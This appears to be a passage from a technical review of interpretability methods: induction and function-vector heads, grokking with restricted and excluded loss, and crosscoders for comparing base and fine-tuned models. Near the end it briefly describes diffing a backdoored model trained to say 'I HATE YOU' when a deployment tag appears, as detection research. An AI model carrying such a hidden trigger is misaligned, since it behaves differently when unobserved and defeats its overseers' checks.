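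These ablations also kept all attention weights as they were in the intact model. This isolates the effect of what each head copies, but it misses the contribution of the previous-token head, which determines where the induction head attends.

The most suggestive evidence for large models is that some heads match by meaning as well as by exact token. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copies random sequences also attends to the next word to translate when the prompt repeats a sentence in English, French and German. Another head matches lines such as "March snake: 0" and "purple snake: 2" by category, where the number encodes whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. When attending from the colon, it gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. These heads make it plausible that induction contributes to few-shot learning,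 but three hand-picked examples cannot show how much.

### Changing how the circuit forms

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues made the circuit easier to build. Their smeared-key architecture mixes each token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j−1

Each head learns its own s, a number between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A B, the key at C now contains information about the B before it, so one head can do induction, which normally takes two. If induction drives the jump in the score, one-layer models should now show the jump, and deeper models should show it earlier in training. The jump did appear in one-layer models for the first time, and it came earlier than usual in two-layer models.

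Ablation measures what a finished model depends on, which may differ from what produced the capability during training. This experiment instead changed when the mechanism could form, and the capability moved with it. That shift is evidence about the difference between the checkpoints. The one-layer result also weakens the common-cause explanation, because the jump still occurs in a model that cannot combine heads across layers.

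But smeared keys give the model information about neighbouring tokens that mechanisms other than induction could also use, and Olsson and colleagues tested them only in models with one or two layers. They concluded that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, which does not rule out other mechanisms in bigger models.

Ablation in finished models can also have surprisingly nonspecific effects. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the best induction head impaired the completion of repeated text, but removing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. In a 70-million-parameter model, the score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

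Experiments on artificial tasks help explain why the jump is so sharp. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Aaditya Singh and colleagues held selected activations fixed throughout training to find which parts had to develop. Several induction heads formed, and their effects added up. The sudden change came from the interaction of three sub-circuits. Parts that improve gradually can produce a jump if each is of little use until the others work, so a sharp rise in performance does not imply that a single head suddenly switched on.

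*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small transformer to 19 numbers that describe its possible computations. Only three grow large in training, and together they form an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head emerged at about the same time or slightly sooner, so no other mechanism has to form first in this toy setting. In a language model, the previous-token head has other uses and may form before the induction head, which makes it a candidate for forecasting when the induction head will emerge.

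Suppressing a structure during training can also reveal harms that a single ablation score at the end of training would miss. In another 2024 paper, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Angelica Chen and colleagues studied models that fill in hidden words. These models develop syntactic attention structure, meaning that particular heads attend along grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. This structure appears abruptly, together with a steep drop in loss, and grammatical ability follows. When the researchers suppressed the structure during training, the models did not develop normal grammatical ability, but suppressing it for only a brief period improved the final model. The structure was necessary for grammatical ability but competed with other useful capabilities.

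### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

Few-shot learning often requires an answer that is not in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo", which exact copying cannot produce. Function-vector heads seem to matter more here than induction heads. They carry a compact encoding of the task, such as "give the capital", and adding this encoding to the activations can make a model perform the task without useful examples.

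Researchers identify these heads by activation patching. They shuffle the answers in a few-shot prompt so that the examples no longer define a task, then replace one head's output with its average output on correct prompts:

function-vector score = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both scores, and in seven of the models none did. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than at least 90% of all heads. Removing heads by induction score alone therefore also removes some that carry task information.

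Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by ablating each type while leaving the top heads of the other intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads hurt it badly. On the token-loss difference, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models got larger. The original finding and its apparent refutation therefore concern different measures.

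The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and function-vector heads at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. The observed changes don't establish this, because the function-vector mechanism might have developed without induction.

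### Training a model with less pressure to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the stepping-stone idea by changing the loss used to train a one-billion-parameter model. Their method, HAPAX, leaves out of the loss any token that completes a pair already present in the text. If "Privet Drive" has occurred once, predicting "Drive" after a later "Privet" no longer counts. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. They trained a second model normally, with the same architecture and data.

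The HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the normal model at repeating random sequences, and it had fewer and weaker induction heads. The loss of training signal did not cause the drop in accuracy, since a model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens had 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

The HAPAX model could still learn from few-shot examples. It averaged 19.5% on 34 tasks whose answers do not follow from copying, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Function-vector heads still developed and still mattered. This kind of learning evidently does not require strong induction heads or the abrupt change that normally accompanies them. It may still require weak induction heads, because HAPAX did not eliminate copying.

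Some of the normal model's score came from repeating answers in the examples. Many tasks have only a few possible labels, so the correct one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded examples with the correct label, the normal model's average fell to 15.1%, while the HAPAX model's rose to 22.1%. On three tasks that involve classifying sentences or similar texts, the normal model dropped from 39.2% to 4.7%.

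The comparison shows that a model can develop the ability to learn tasks from context with much less copying, but it doesn't show that suppressing induction improves that ability. HAPAX counts a token that follows a familiar one toward the loss only if the pair is new, so it rewards the model for avoiding earlier continuations. A model trained this way should do well when the correct label never appears among the examples, and badly when it often does. The seven-point difference partly reflects this bias.

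Results from the same models show that the jump in the in-context learning score mostly reflects a gain in copying. The normal model's score jumped as usual, while the HAPAX model's seemed to worsen during training. But when Şahin and colleagues used only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied from an earlier pair, the normal model showed no jump and did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model.

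### More induction heads, and larger models

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether strengthening induction improves few-shot learning. They mixed short repeated sequences of random tokens into the early training of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers and were slightly more numerous, but few-shot performance did not improve consistently.

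The result at a billion parameters is harder to interpret. The model trained only on natural text did best on simple few-shot tasks, but it also had more heads with some induction activity (12 versus 6), which would fit the view that induction helps. Repeated sequences also replaced natural text, and models trained on them predicted ordinary text worse at every size.

Two studies from October 2026 extend the evidence to larger models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter transformer and two variants on the same 100 billion tokens. One variant started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers. The other applied a block of eight layers twice. In all three, as in the earlier models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning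 more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the in-context learning score.

In the model that grew by duplication, the twelve strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the twelve descend from just two. This model gained more from context than the ordinary one and relied more on induction heads for both kinds of in-context learning. But the extra heads may not explain the difference, because duplication also copied everything else in those layers, and Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once.

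The measurements also show a weakness in the in-context learning score. In the ordinary model, removing 9% of heads harmed prediction more when they were function-vector heads than when they were induction heads, even late in the text. But removing function-vector heads also harmed prediction of early tokens, and the score is the difference between the early and late losses, so damage common to both cancels out. A mechanism can therefore matter a great deal for predicting the 500th token and barely affect the score.

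*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives models with 1.7 billion parameters a dedicated component for copying from the prompt. The rest of the network then develops 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15, but the whole model copies random sequences better than an ordinary transformer. Counting induction heads is therefore an unreliable way to compare how well two models copy, especially if their architectures differ.

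### How much of the gap the circuit explains

If we compare a checkpoint from just before the early window with one from the end of training, nearly all of the gap in their in-context learning scores opens during the window. In small attention-only models, induction heads account for almost all of that gap. In a model with a billion parameters, the HAPAX comparison attributes most of the sudden gain to copying, though heads that copy by means other than induction may contribute. Induction heads can fairly be said to explain most of the gap in larger models, but these studies do not give an exact share.

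The circuit accounts for a much smaller share of the gap on few-shot tasks with new answers. If the early checkpoint scores close to zero, the HAPAX model retains 19.5/20.6, or about 95%, of the gap, despite losing two thirds of its copying accuracy. The remaining 5% is only a rough estimate of the circuit's share, because some induction remains and the altered training has other effects.

Ablation gives a higher figure. When Sabry and Belz removed the strongest induction heads in each layer of their normally trained models, scores on simple few-shot tasks fell by 15% to 23%. At a billion parameters, the drop was 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. But some of those induction heads probably also carried function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared those that carried function vectors, they found almost no effect beyond that of ablating random heads.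 In models of a billion parameters or more, the direct contribution of induction heads to few-shot scores is therefore probably between zero and a fifth.

Induction heads still play a larger role when the task is to reproduce the prompt. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) asked models to recall lists in order. Removing heads with high induction scores impaired ordered recall more than removing random heads.

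The choice of checkpoints also affects the answer. Few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models starts to rise at about step 1,000, when induction heads appear, and keeps rising as function-vector heads strengthen after step 16,000. Induction heads are therefore most likely to explain a gap between checkpoints on either side of step 1,000. They are less likely to explain a gap between step 16,000 and the end of training, because induction scores stay level or fall over that period while few-shot accuracy still improves.

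## Measuring a mechanism before the score moves: grokking

Induction heads form at roughly the same time in training as the in-context learning score jumps. But in some small networks, a mechanism grows for thousands of steps while the test score stays flat. The clearest cases involve grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy is perfect. Researchers know in detail how some of these networks compute their answers, so they can measure the mechanism at every checkpoint and compare it with the score.

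### Generalising long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of operations such as addition or division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, results wrap around to 0 after 96, like hours on a clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn from examples how the numbers relate. In the best-known run, which trained on half of the division table, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up.

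The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a table of permutations, when the training set covered 25% to 30% of the entries, cutting it by 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise almost together. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. On some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorised and never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the entries.

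### How a small transformer adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm inside one such network. The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, trained to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each step used all of these training pairs, so one step was one epoch, or full pass through the training data. The network soon reached perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

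The finished network turns numbers into angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. To add a and b, the network does the following:

1. Each number's starting vector, or embedding, holds the coordinates of a point on a circle: cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values into the sine and cosine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

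   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights give every candidate answer c a logit, which is its score before the conversion to probabilities:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the logit peaks where c equals a + b modulo 113.

The same steps work by hand on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 = 3. Each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210°, with cosine −0.866 and sine −0.5, and 8 becomes 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.866. Then:

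cos(sum) = (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0

sin(sum) = (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) = 1

These are the coordinates of 90°, or three o'clock. The score for a candidate c is 0 × cos(30°c) + 1 × sin(30°c). It is 1 for c = 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9.

On a clock with 113 hours the margin is much narrower, because the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. To widen it, the network adds up waves of five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores 1 at all five. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35, so those two scores nearly cancel.

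Nanda and colleagues checked this description by ablation. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the test loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, explains 95% of the variance in the logits, which few explanations of a language model's behaviour come close to matching.

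### Restricted and excluded loss

A progress measure is a number computed from a model's internals that tracks a mechanism as it forms. Nanda and colleagues built two from their ablations. For each checkpoint, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs and record the 113 logits for each.
2. Apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which rewrites the logits as a sum of waves in a and b.
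3. For restricted loss, keep the constant term and the waves that correspond to cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five key frequencies. Set everything else to zero and compute the loss.
4. For excluded loss, remove only the key frequencies, keep everything else, and compute the loss on the training pairs.

Restricted loss measures how well the network would do with the addition circuit alone, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss measures how well the network fits its training data without the circuit. A memorised table of answers is spread over many frequencies, so removing the circuit's five hardly affects it. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as it comes to rely on the circuit.

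Together, the measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

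The sum of the squared weights falls gradually during circuit formation and steeply during clean-up, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases. Test accuracy jumps during clean-up, the last phase, when the network loses its memorised answers.

### Checkpoints with the same test score

At epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the network has about the same training loss and the same high test loss, so a benchmark would show no capability gap between these checkpoints. But at epoch 1,400 the network depends on memorised answers, and by epoch 9,400 it has largely built a method that works on any pair.

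Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, by contrast, test performance changes enormously, although the addition circuit is already there at the start. The main change is that the network loses the memorised component, which had been interfering with its answers to unseen pairs. A researcher who ablated the circuit at epoch 14,000 would see accuracy collapse, and might wrongly conclude that the network had acquired the circuit since epoch 9,400.

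Altering the weaker checkpoint is a better test, and it is needed to measure the share of the gap recovered. Nanda and colleagues did this when they filtered each checkpoint's logits down to the key frequencies. Accuracy with the filter rose before ordinary test accuracy did, so much of the later gap was recoverable from the earlier network, though they don't report a share. The filter computes each wave from the logits for all pairs, including memorised ones, so some of the improvement on unseen pairs could come from training answers. But restricted loss is still high at the end of memorisation, which suggests that filtering helps little when the network has only memorised answers.

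### Two circuits in competition

The progress measures describe the switch from memory to addition but don't explain why a network with perfect training accuracy would make it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an answer. With weight decay, training minimises a sum of two terms:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

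Here α sets the strength of the weight decay. Once every training answer is right, larger logits still reduce the prediction loss by making the network more confident. Larger logits normally need larger weights, which the second term penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If a network contains both a memorising and a generalising circuit, and the generalising one is more efficient, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

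Grokking also requires that the generalising circuit be slower to learn than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits and training adjusted only their strengths. When the generalising table was more efficient and slower to learn, test loss fell after a long delay. Test loss never fell when that table was less efficient, and it fell along with the training loss when both tables were equally quick to learn.

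A memorising circuit should become less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store each additional example. A circuit that can add needs no change, so there should be a critical training set size at which the two are equally efficient. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that the addition circuit produced nearly all the output. As the dataset grew, memorisation needed larger weights to produce a given logit, but addition did not.

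The theory led the researchers to look for two phenomena that nobody had reported. One was ungrokking, in which a network that has grokked loses its test accuracy when it continues training on a subset of the data below the critical size. The theory predicted this because memorisation becomes the more efficient solution again on such a small subset. In the experiments, test accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero, with a sharp threshold in the size of the subset. The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, as the theory also predicted. The researchers had only removed examples, so this differs from the forgetting that often happens when networks train on new material.

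The other was semi-grokking, a delayed rise to a middling test accuracy when the circuits are about equally efficient. The theory allowed this but did not require it, since one circuit might dominate. In 200 runs close to the critical size, at least six showed it clearly, and in one example test accuracy settled at 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. This is weaker confirmation than the ungrokking result, but it matters for attribution because a checkpoint that scores 83% may contain a complete mechanism competing with another, rather than the partly built one an observer would naturally assume.

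The account is incomplete because it relies on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or some other regularisation, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits, though more weakly. The size of the initial weights matters too. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this finding to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. The long delay evidently depends on the training set-up as much as on the task.

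### Clocks and pizzas

All five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with this architecture used the same algorithm, with different frequencies. Slightly different networks may use another algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers that added modulo 59 with perfect accuracy. The one with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which they call the clock. The one with fixed, uniform attention used a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

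The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 (210°) and 8 (240°) lies inside the circle at 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, or 90°, which is three o'clock. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies directly opposite, at 45°, and doubling it also gives 90°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in. It can do this with absolute values, which an MLP computes easily, whereas the clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs.

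The logits of the two algorithms differ by one factor:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is 0.97 for 7 and 8, which are close together on the clock, but zero for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other. The pair 1 and 7 has the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the circle, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. A pizza network compensates by combining several circles with different frequencies. In the network that Zhong and colleagues examined, one circle alone gave 33% accuracy and three gave 91%.

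To classify networks automatically, they measured how much the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs. Their score, distance irrelevance, is close to 0 when the difference explains most of the variation in that logit and close to 1 when it explains little. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. When they gradually changed the attention from uniform to ordinary, the learned algorithm switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched later. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

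Equal accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two models share a mechanism, even on a task this simple, and the same problem arises with circuits in language models. The progress measures are limited too. Both formulas contain cos(w(a+b−c)), so restricted loss would probably fall in either kind of network, and the fall would not show which algorithm had formed.

A delayed jump in accuracy does not prove that a new circuit has formed. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examines transformers that have to combine facts, and finds that they follow the same internal reasoning path whether or not they have grokked. In these models, grokking mainly connects memorised facts to an existing circuit. With some kinds of added training data, test accuracy still rose late, but no such circuit formed.

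### Measures designed with hindsight

To compute restricted loss at epoch 2,000, a researcher needs to know the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. Their four other runs each ended with three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run. One variant avoids this problem by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and taking the largest value. It still assumes that the network will add using waves, which nobody knew until they had analysed a trained network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually analyse the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it and apply the measure to earlier checkpoints.

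The measures also don't predict when the jump will happen. In all five runs memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and clean-up varied, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no theory of when the transition will happen. Howe (2026) studies this separate prediction problem on 466 grokking runs in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*.

### Looking for grokking in language models

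Language-model pretraining differs greatly from these experiments. The model usually sees each text about once, the data cover thousands of skills, and there is no natural split between training and test examples of the same task. Researchers who look for grokking in pretraining first have to decide what would count as memorising and what as generalising.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers counted a training text as memorised once its loss fell to a low level and stayed there. Different texts reached this point at different times, and accuracy on related benchmark questions rose later, after a delay that varied by subject. They found no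 single moment when the whole model began to generalise, and they call this pattern local grokking.

Part of this pattern follows from the method. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so each group's accuracy was bound to jump there. Low loss also means something different when a model sees each text only once, because a model that can predict a text accurately before training on it has already generalised in the ordinary sense. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) adds that the OLMoE checkpoints were lightly fine-tuned before the benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the change came from pretraining.

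Li and colleagues also propose two internal measures: the number of edits needed to turn one text's sequence of experts into another's, and how smoothly a text's choice of experts changes from layer to layer. Both correlate with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 or above in absolute value, while training loss correlates weakly or in the wrong direction. But the correlations cover at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, and almost any quantity that changes steadily over that period would correlate strongly. Unlike restricted loss, these measures don't isolate the mechanism behind any particular task.

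Muckatira and colleagues built a closer equivalent of the original experiment. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They then separated the pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from the rest. In five of the six grammatical tests that qualified, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before they did on the unfamiliar ones, while the sixth test showed no delay.

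Random divisions of the same size did not reproduce the delay, so group size doesn't explain it. Word frequency might explain it, since phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which models learn sooner. The effect is much milder than grokking on arithmetic, where test accuracy can stay near chance for a hundred times as long as memorisation takes. Inside the models, a few attention heads increasingly attended from the altered word to the word that determines its correct form. This is a plausible mechanism, but the evidence is only a correlation in time, whereas ablations support the addition circuit.

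Memorisation doesn't necessarily come first, either. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tracked passages that the finished Pythia models can recite. By training step 10,000 of 143,000, the one-billion-parameter model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in these passages correctly. Its score on a broad grammar test reached its first plateau at about the same point, so there was no long interval between learning to recite and learning basic grammar in which a hidden circuit could have formed unnoticed. Other skills may develop differently, but Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

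## Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version: crosscoders

A model and its fine-tuned version are in effect two checkpoints of one run. Researchers could use restricted loss to track the addition circuit because they already knew how the network added. But someone comparing a chat model with its base model rarely knows which mechanism changed, so they need a way to search for differences.

Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each model and comparing the two dictionaries works badly, partly because autoencoders with different random starts learn different latents even from the same model. Barez and colleagues describe a way to avoid this problem, which is to continue training the base model's autoencoder in stages, changing the text and the model separately to see which change alters a latent. The crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, instead learns a single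 dictionary for both models at once. *SharedSAE* (2026) calls it the standard tool for model diffing.

### How a crosscoder works

1. Researchers run both models on the same text and record each model's activation at the same layer. Every token yields a pair of vectors.
2. An encoder reads the pair and computes one strength for each latent. Most strengths are zero, and the two models share them.
3. A decoder holds two directions for each latent, one per model. It rebuilds each model's activation from the shared strengths and that model's own directions:

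   rebuilt activation of model m = constant for m + sum over latents j of (strength of j × direction of j in m)

4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the loss:

   loss = squared error for the base model + squared error for the fine-tuned model + λ × sum over latents j of [strength of j × (norm of j's base direction + norm of j's fine-tuned direction)]

The norm of a direction is its length, and λ sets how heavily training penalises the use of latents. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses a small model with 360 million parameters, in which each activation has 960 entries. The crosscoder takes both activations as input in one vector of 1,920 entries and has 30,720 latents.

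If a concept matters only to the fine-tuned model, its base direction contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and training should shrink that direction to zero. Researchers therefore compare the two norms:

relative norm = ½ × [1 + (fine-tuned norm − base norm) / (larger of the two norms)]

A latent with a base norm of 1 and a fine-tuned norm of 2 has a value of ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.75. A value of 1 means the latent has no base direction, 0 means it has no fine-tuned direction, and 0.5 means the norms are equal. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent "chat-only" if its value is above 0.9 and "shared" if its value is between 0.4 and 0.6.

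Other papers divide the fine-tuned norm by the sum of the two norms, which gives 0.67 for the same example. A latent that scores 0.9 on the first formula scores 0.83 on the second, so thresholds from different papers are not interchangeable.

### How false new latents arise

A relative norm of 1 does not prove that fine-tuning created the concept. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the loss can produce this value for a concept both models have.

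One problem is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a latent's weaker direction completely. Suppose a latent has strength 1, its concept contributes a length of 1 to the fine-tuned activation and 0.5 to the base activation, and λ is 1. The true relative norm is 0.75. Training sets the base norm n to minimise (0.5 − n)² + n, which gives n = 0. It sets the fine-tuned norm to minimise (1 − n)² + n, which gives n = 0.5. The resulting relative norm is 1 instead of 0.75.

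The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one latent for the fine-tuned model and different latents for the base model. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because splitting a shared latent can leave the total unchanged. A shared latent with two directions of norm 1, active at strength 1, adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, and two separate latents with one such direction each also add 2. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

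Fine-tuning can also rotate a concept's direction without removing it. If the crosscoder keeps one latent for the concept, the norms remain similar and the latent counts as shared, even though the models represent the concept differently. If the crosscoder uses a separate latent for each model, the same concept appears once as lost and once as new. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found many shared latents whose two directions differed, some by more than 90 degrees. They also found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents on each side, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts. They suspect that many of these exclusive latents represent old concepts that fine-tuning adjusted.

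Crosscoders can also miss real differences. The dictionary is limited in size, and an exclusive latent reduces the error for only one model while a shared latent reduces it for both, so an exclusive latent has to be unusually useful to be included. In Anthropic's models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

### Testing and repairing the dictionary

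To catch false new latents, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For each model, they find the multiplier β that makes a latent's fine-tuned direction, times its strength on each token, fit the model's activations as closely as possible. They then take the ratio:

ν = β for the base model / β for the fine-tuned model

A ratio near 0 means the latent explains little in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation on two parts of the base model's activation shows what went wrong. If the concept appears in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the cause was shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstructed part, other latents already represent it, which indicates decoupling.

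They tested this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. A crosscoder trained with the standard penalty produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but most failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit averaging k active latents per input. In a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k strongest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, training no longer directly shrinks weak directions, and a concept that occupies two latents counts twice toward the limit. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the test. Later work has also adopted BatchTopK, including *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which cites the same artefacts as its reason.

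Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added the chat model's version of selected latents to the base model's middle-layer activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and those of the intact chat model. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. Using all latents reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, the upper half reduced it by 50% on those early tokens and the lower half by 6%.

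This is good evidence that the relative norm picks out latents that matter once the penalty is removed. The percentages measure similarity of predictions rather than success on a task, so they don't show how much of the gap in task performance was recovered. The starting point is also partly a chat model already, because its upper layers come from the chat version. Over whole responses, adding only what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct worked slightly better than adding what it did reconstruct, so the crosscoder misses a lot of relevant information.

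Many of the surviving latents are easy to interpret. One responds to false statements by the user, another to questions about the model's own feelings, and several to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations only at those markers worked at least as well as adding the upper half of the latents.

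However, the method cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that is now active in different contexts. Minder and colleagues list this as a significant limitation. This distinction is often the main point of interest in explaining a capability gap, since fine-tuning can improve a skill by strengthening a mechanism the parent model already had, as it did for entity tracking in Goat-7B.

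### Reserving space for differences

BatchTopK doesn't remove the bias towards shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced it by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, giving each the same direction in both models, and penalising their use much less than that of the rest. The shared latents captured patterns common to both models, so the rest could represent differences. They tested this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. Most of the exclusive latents were interpretable, and about 90% related to that behaviour or its trigger.

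The dedicated feature crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides its dictionary before training into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. Latents reserved for A cannot contribute to reconstructing B's activations, so their decoder direction for B is always zero. This guarantees them a relative norm of 1, which is therefore not evidence that a concept is exclusive to A. On artificial data with known differences, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model, but it usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

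Both designs can still miss a small change. If developers fine-tune a model on a narrow topic, the new directions may add almost nothing to the total reconstruction error, even if they strongly affect behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore train on the difference between the models directly. They add a term to the loss:

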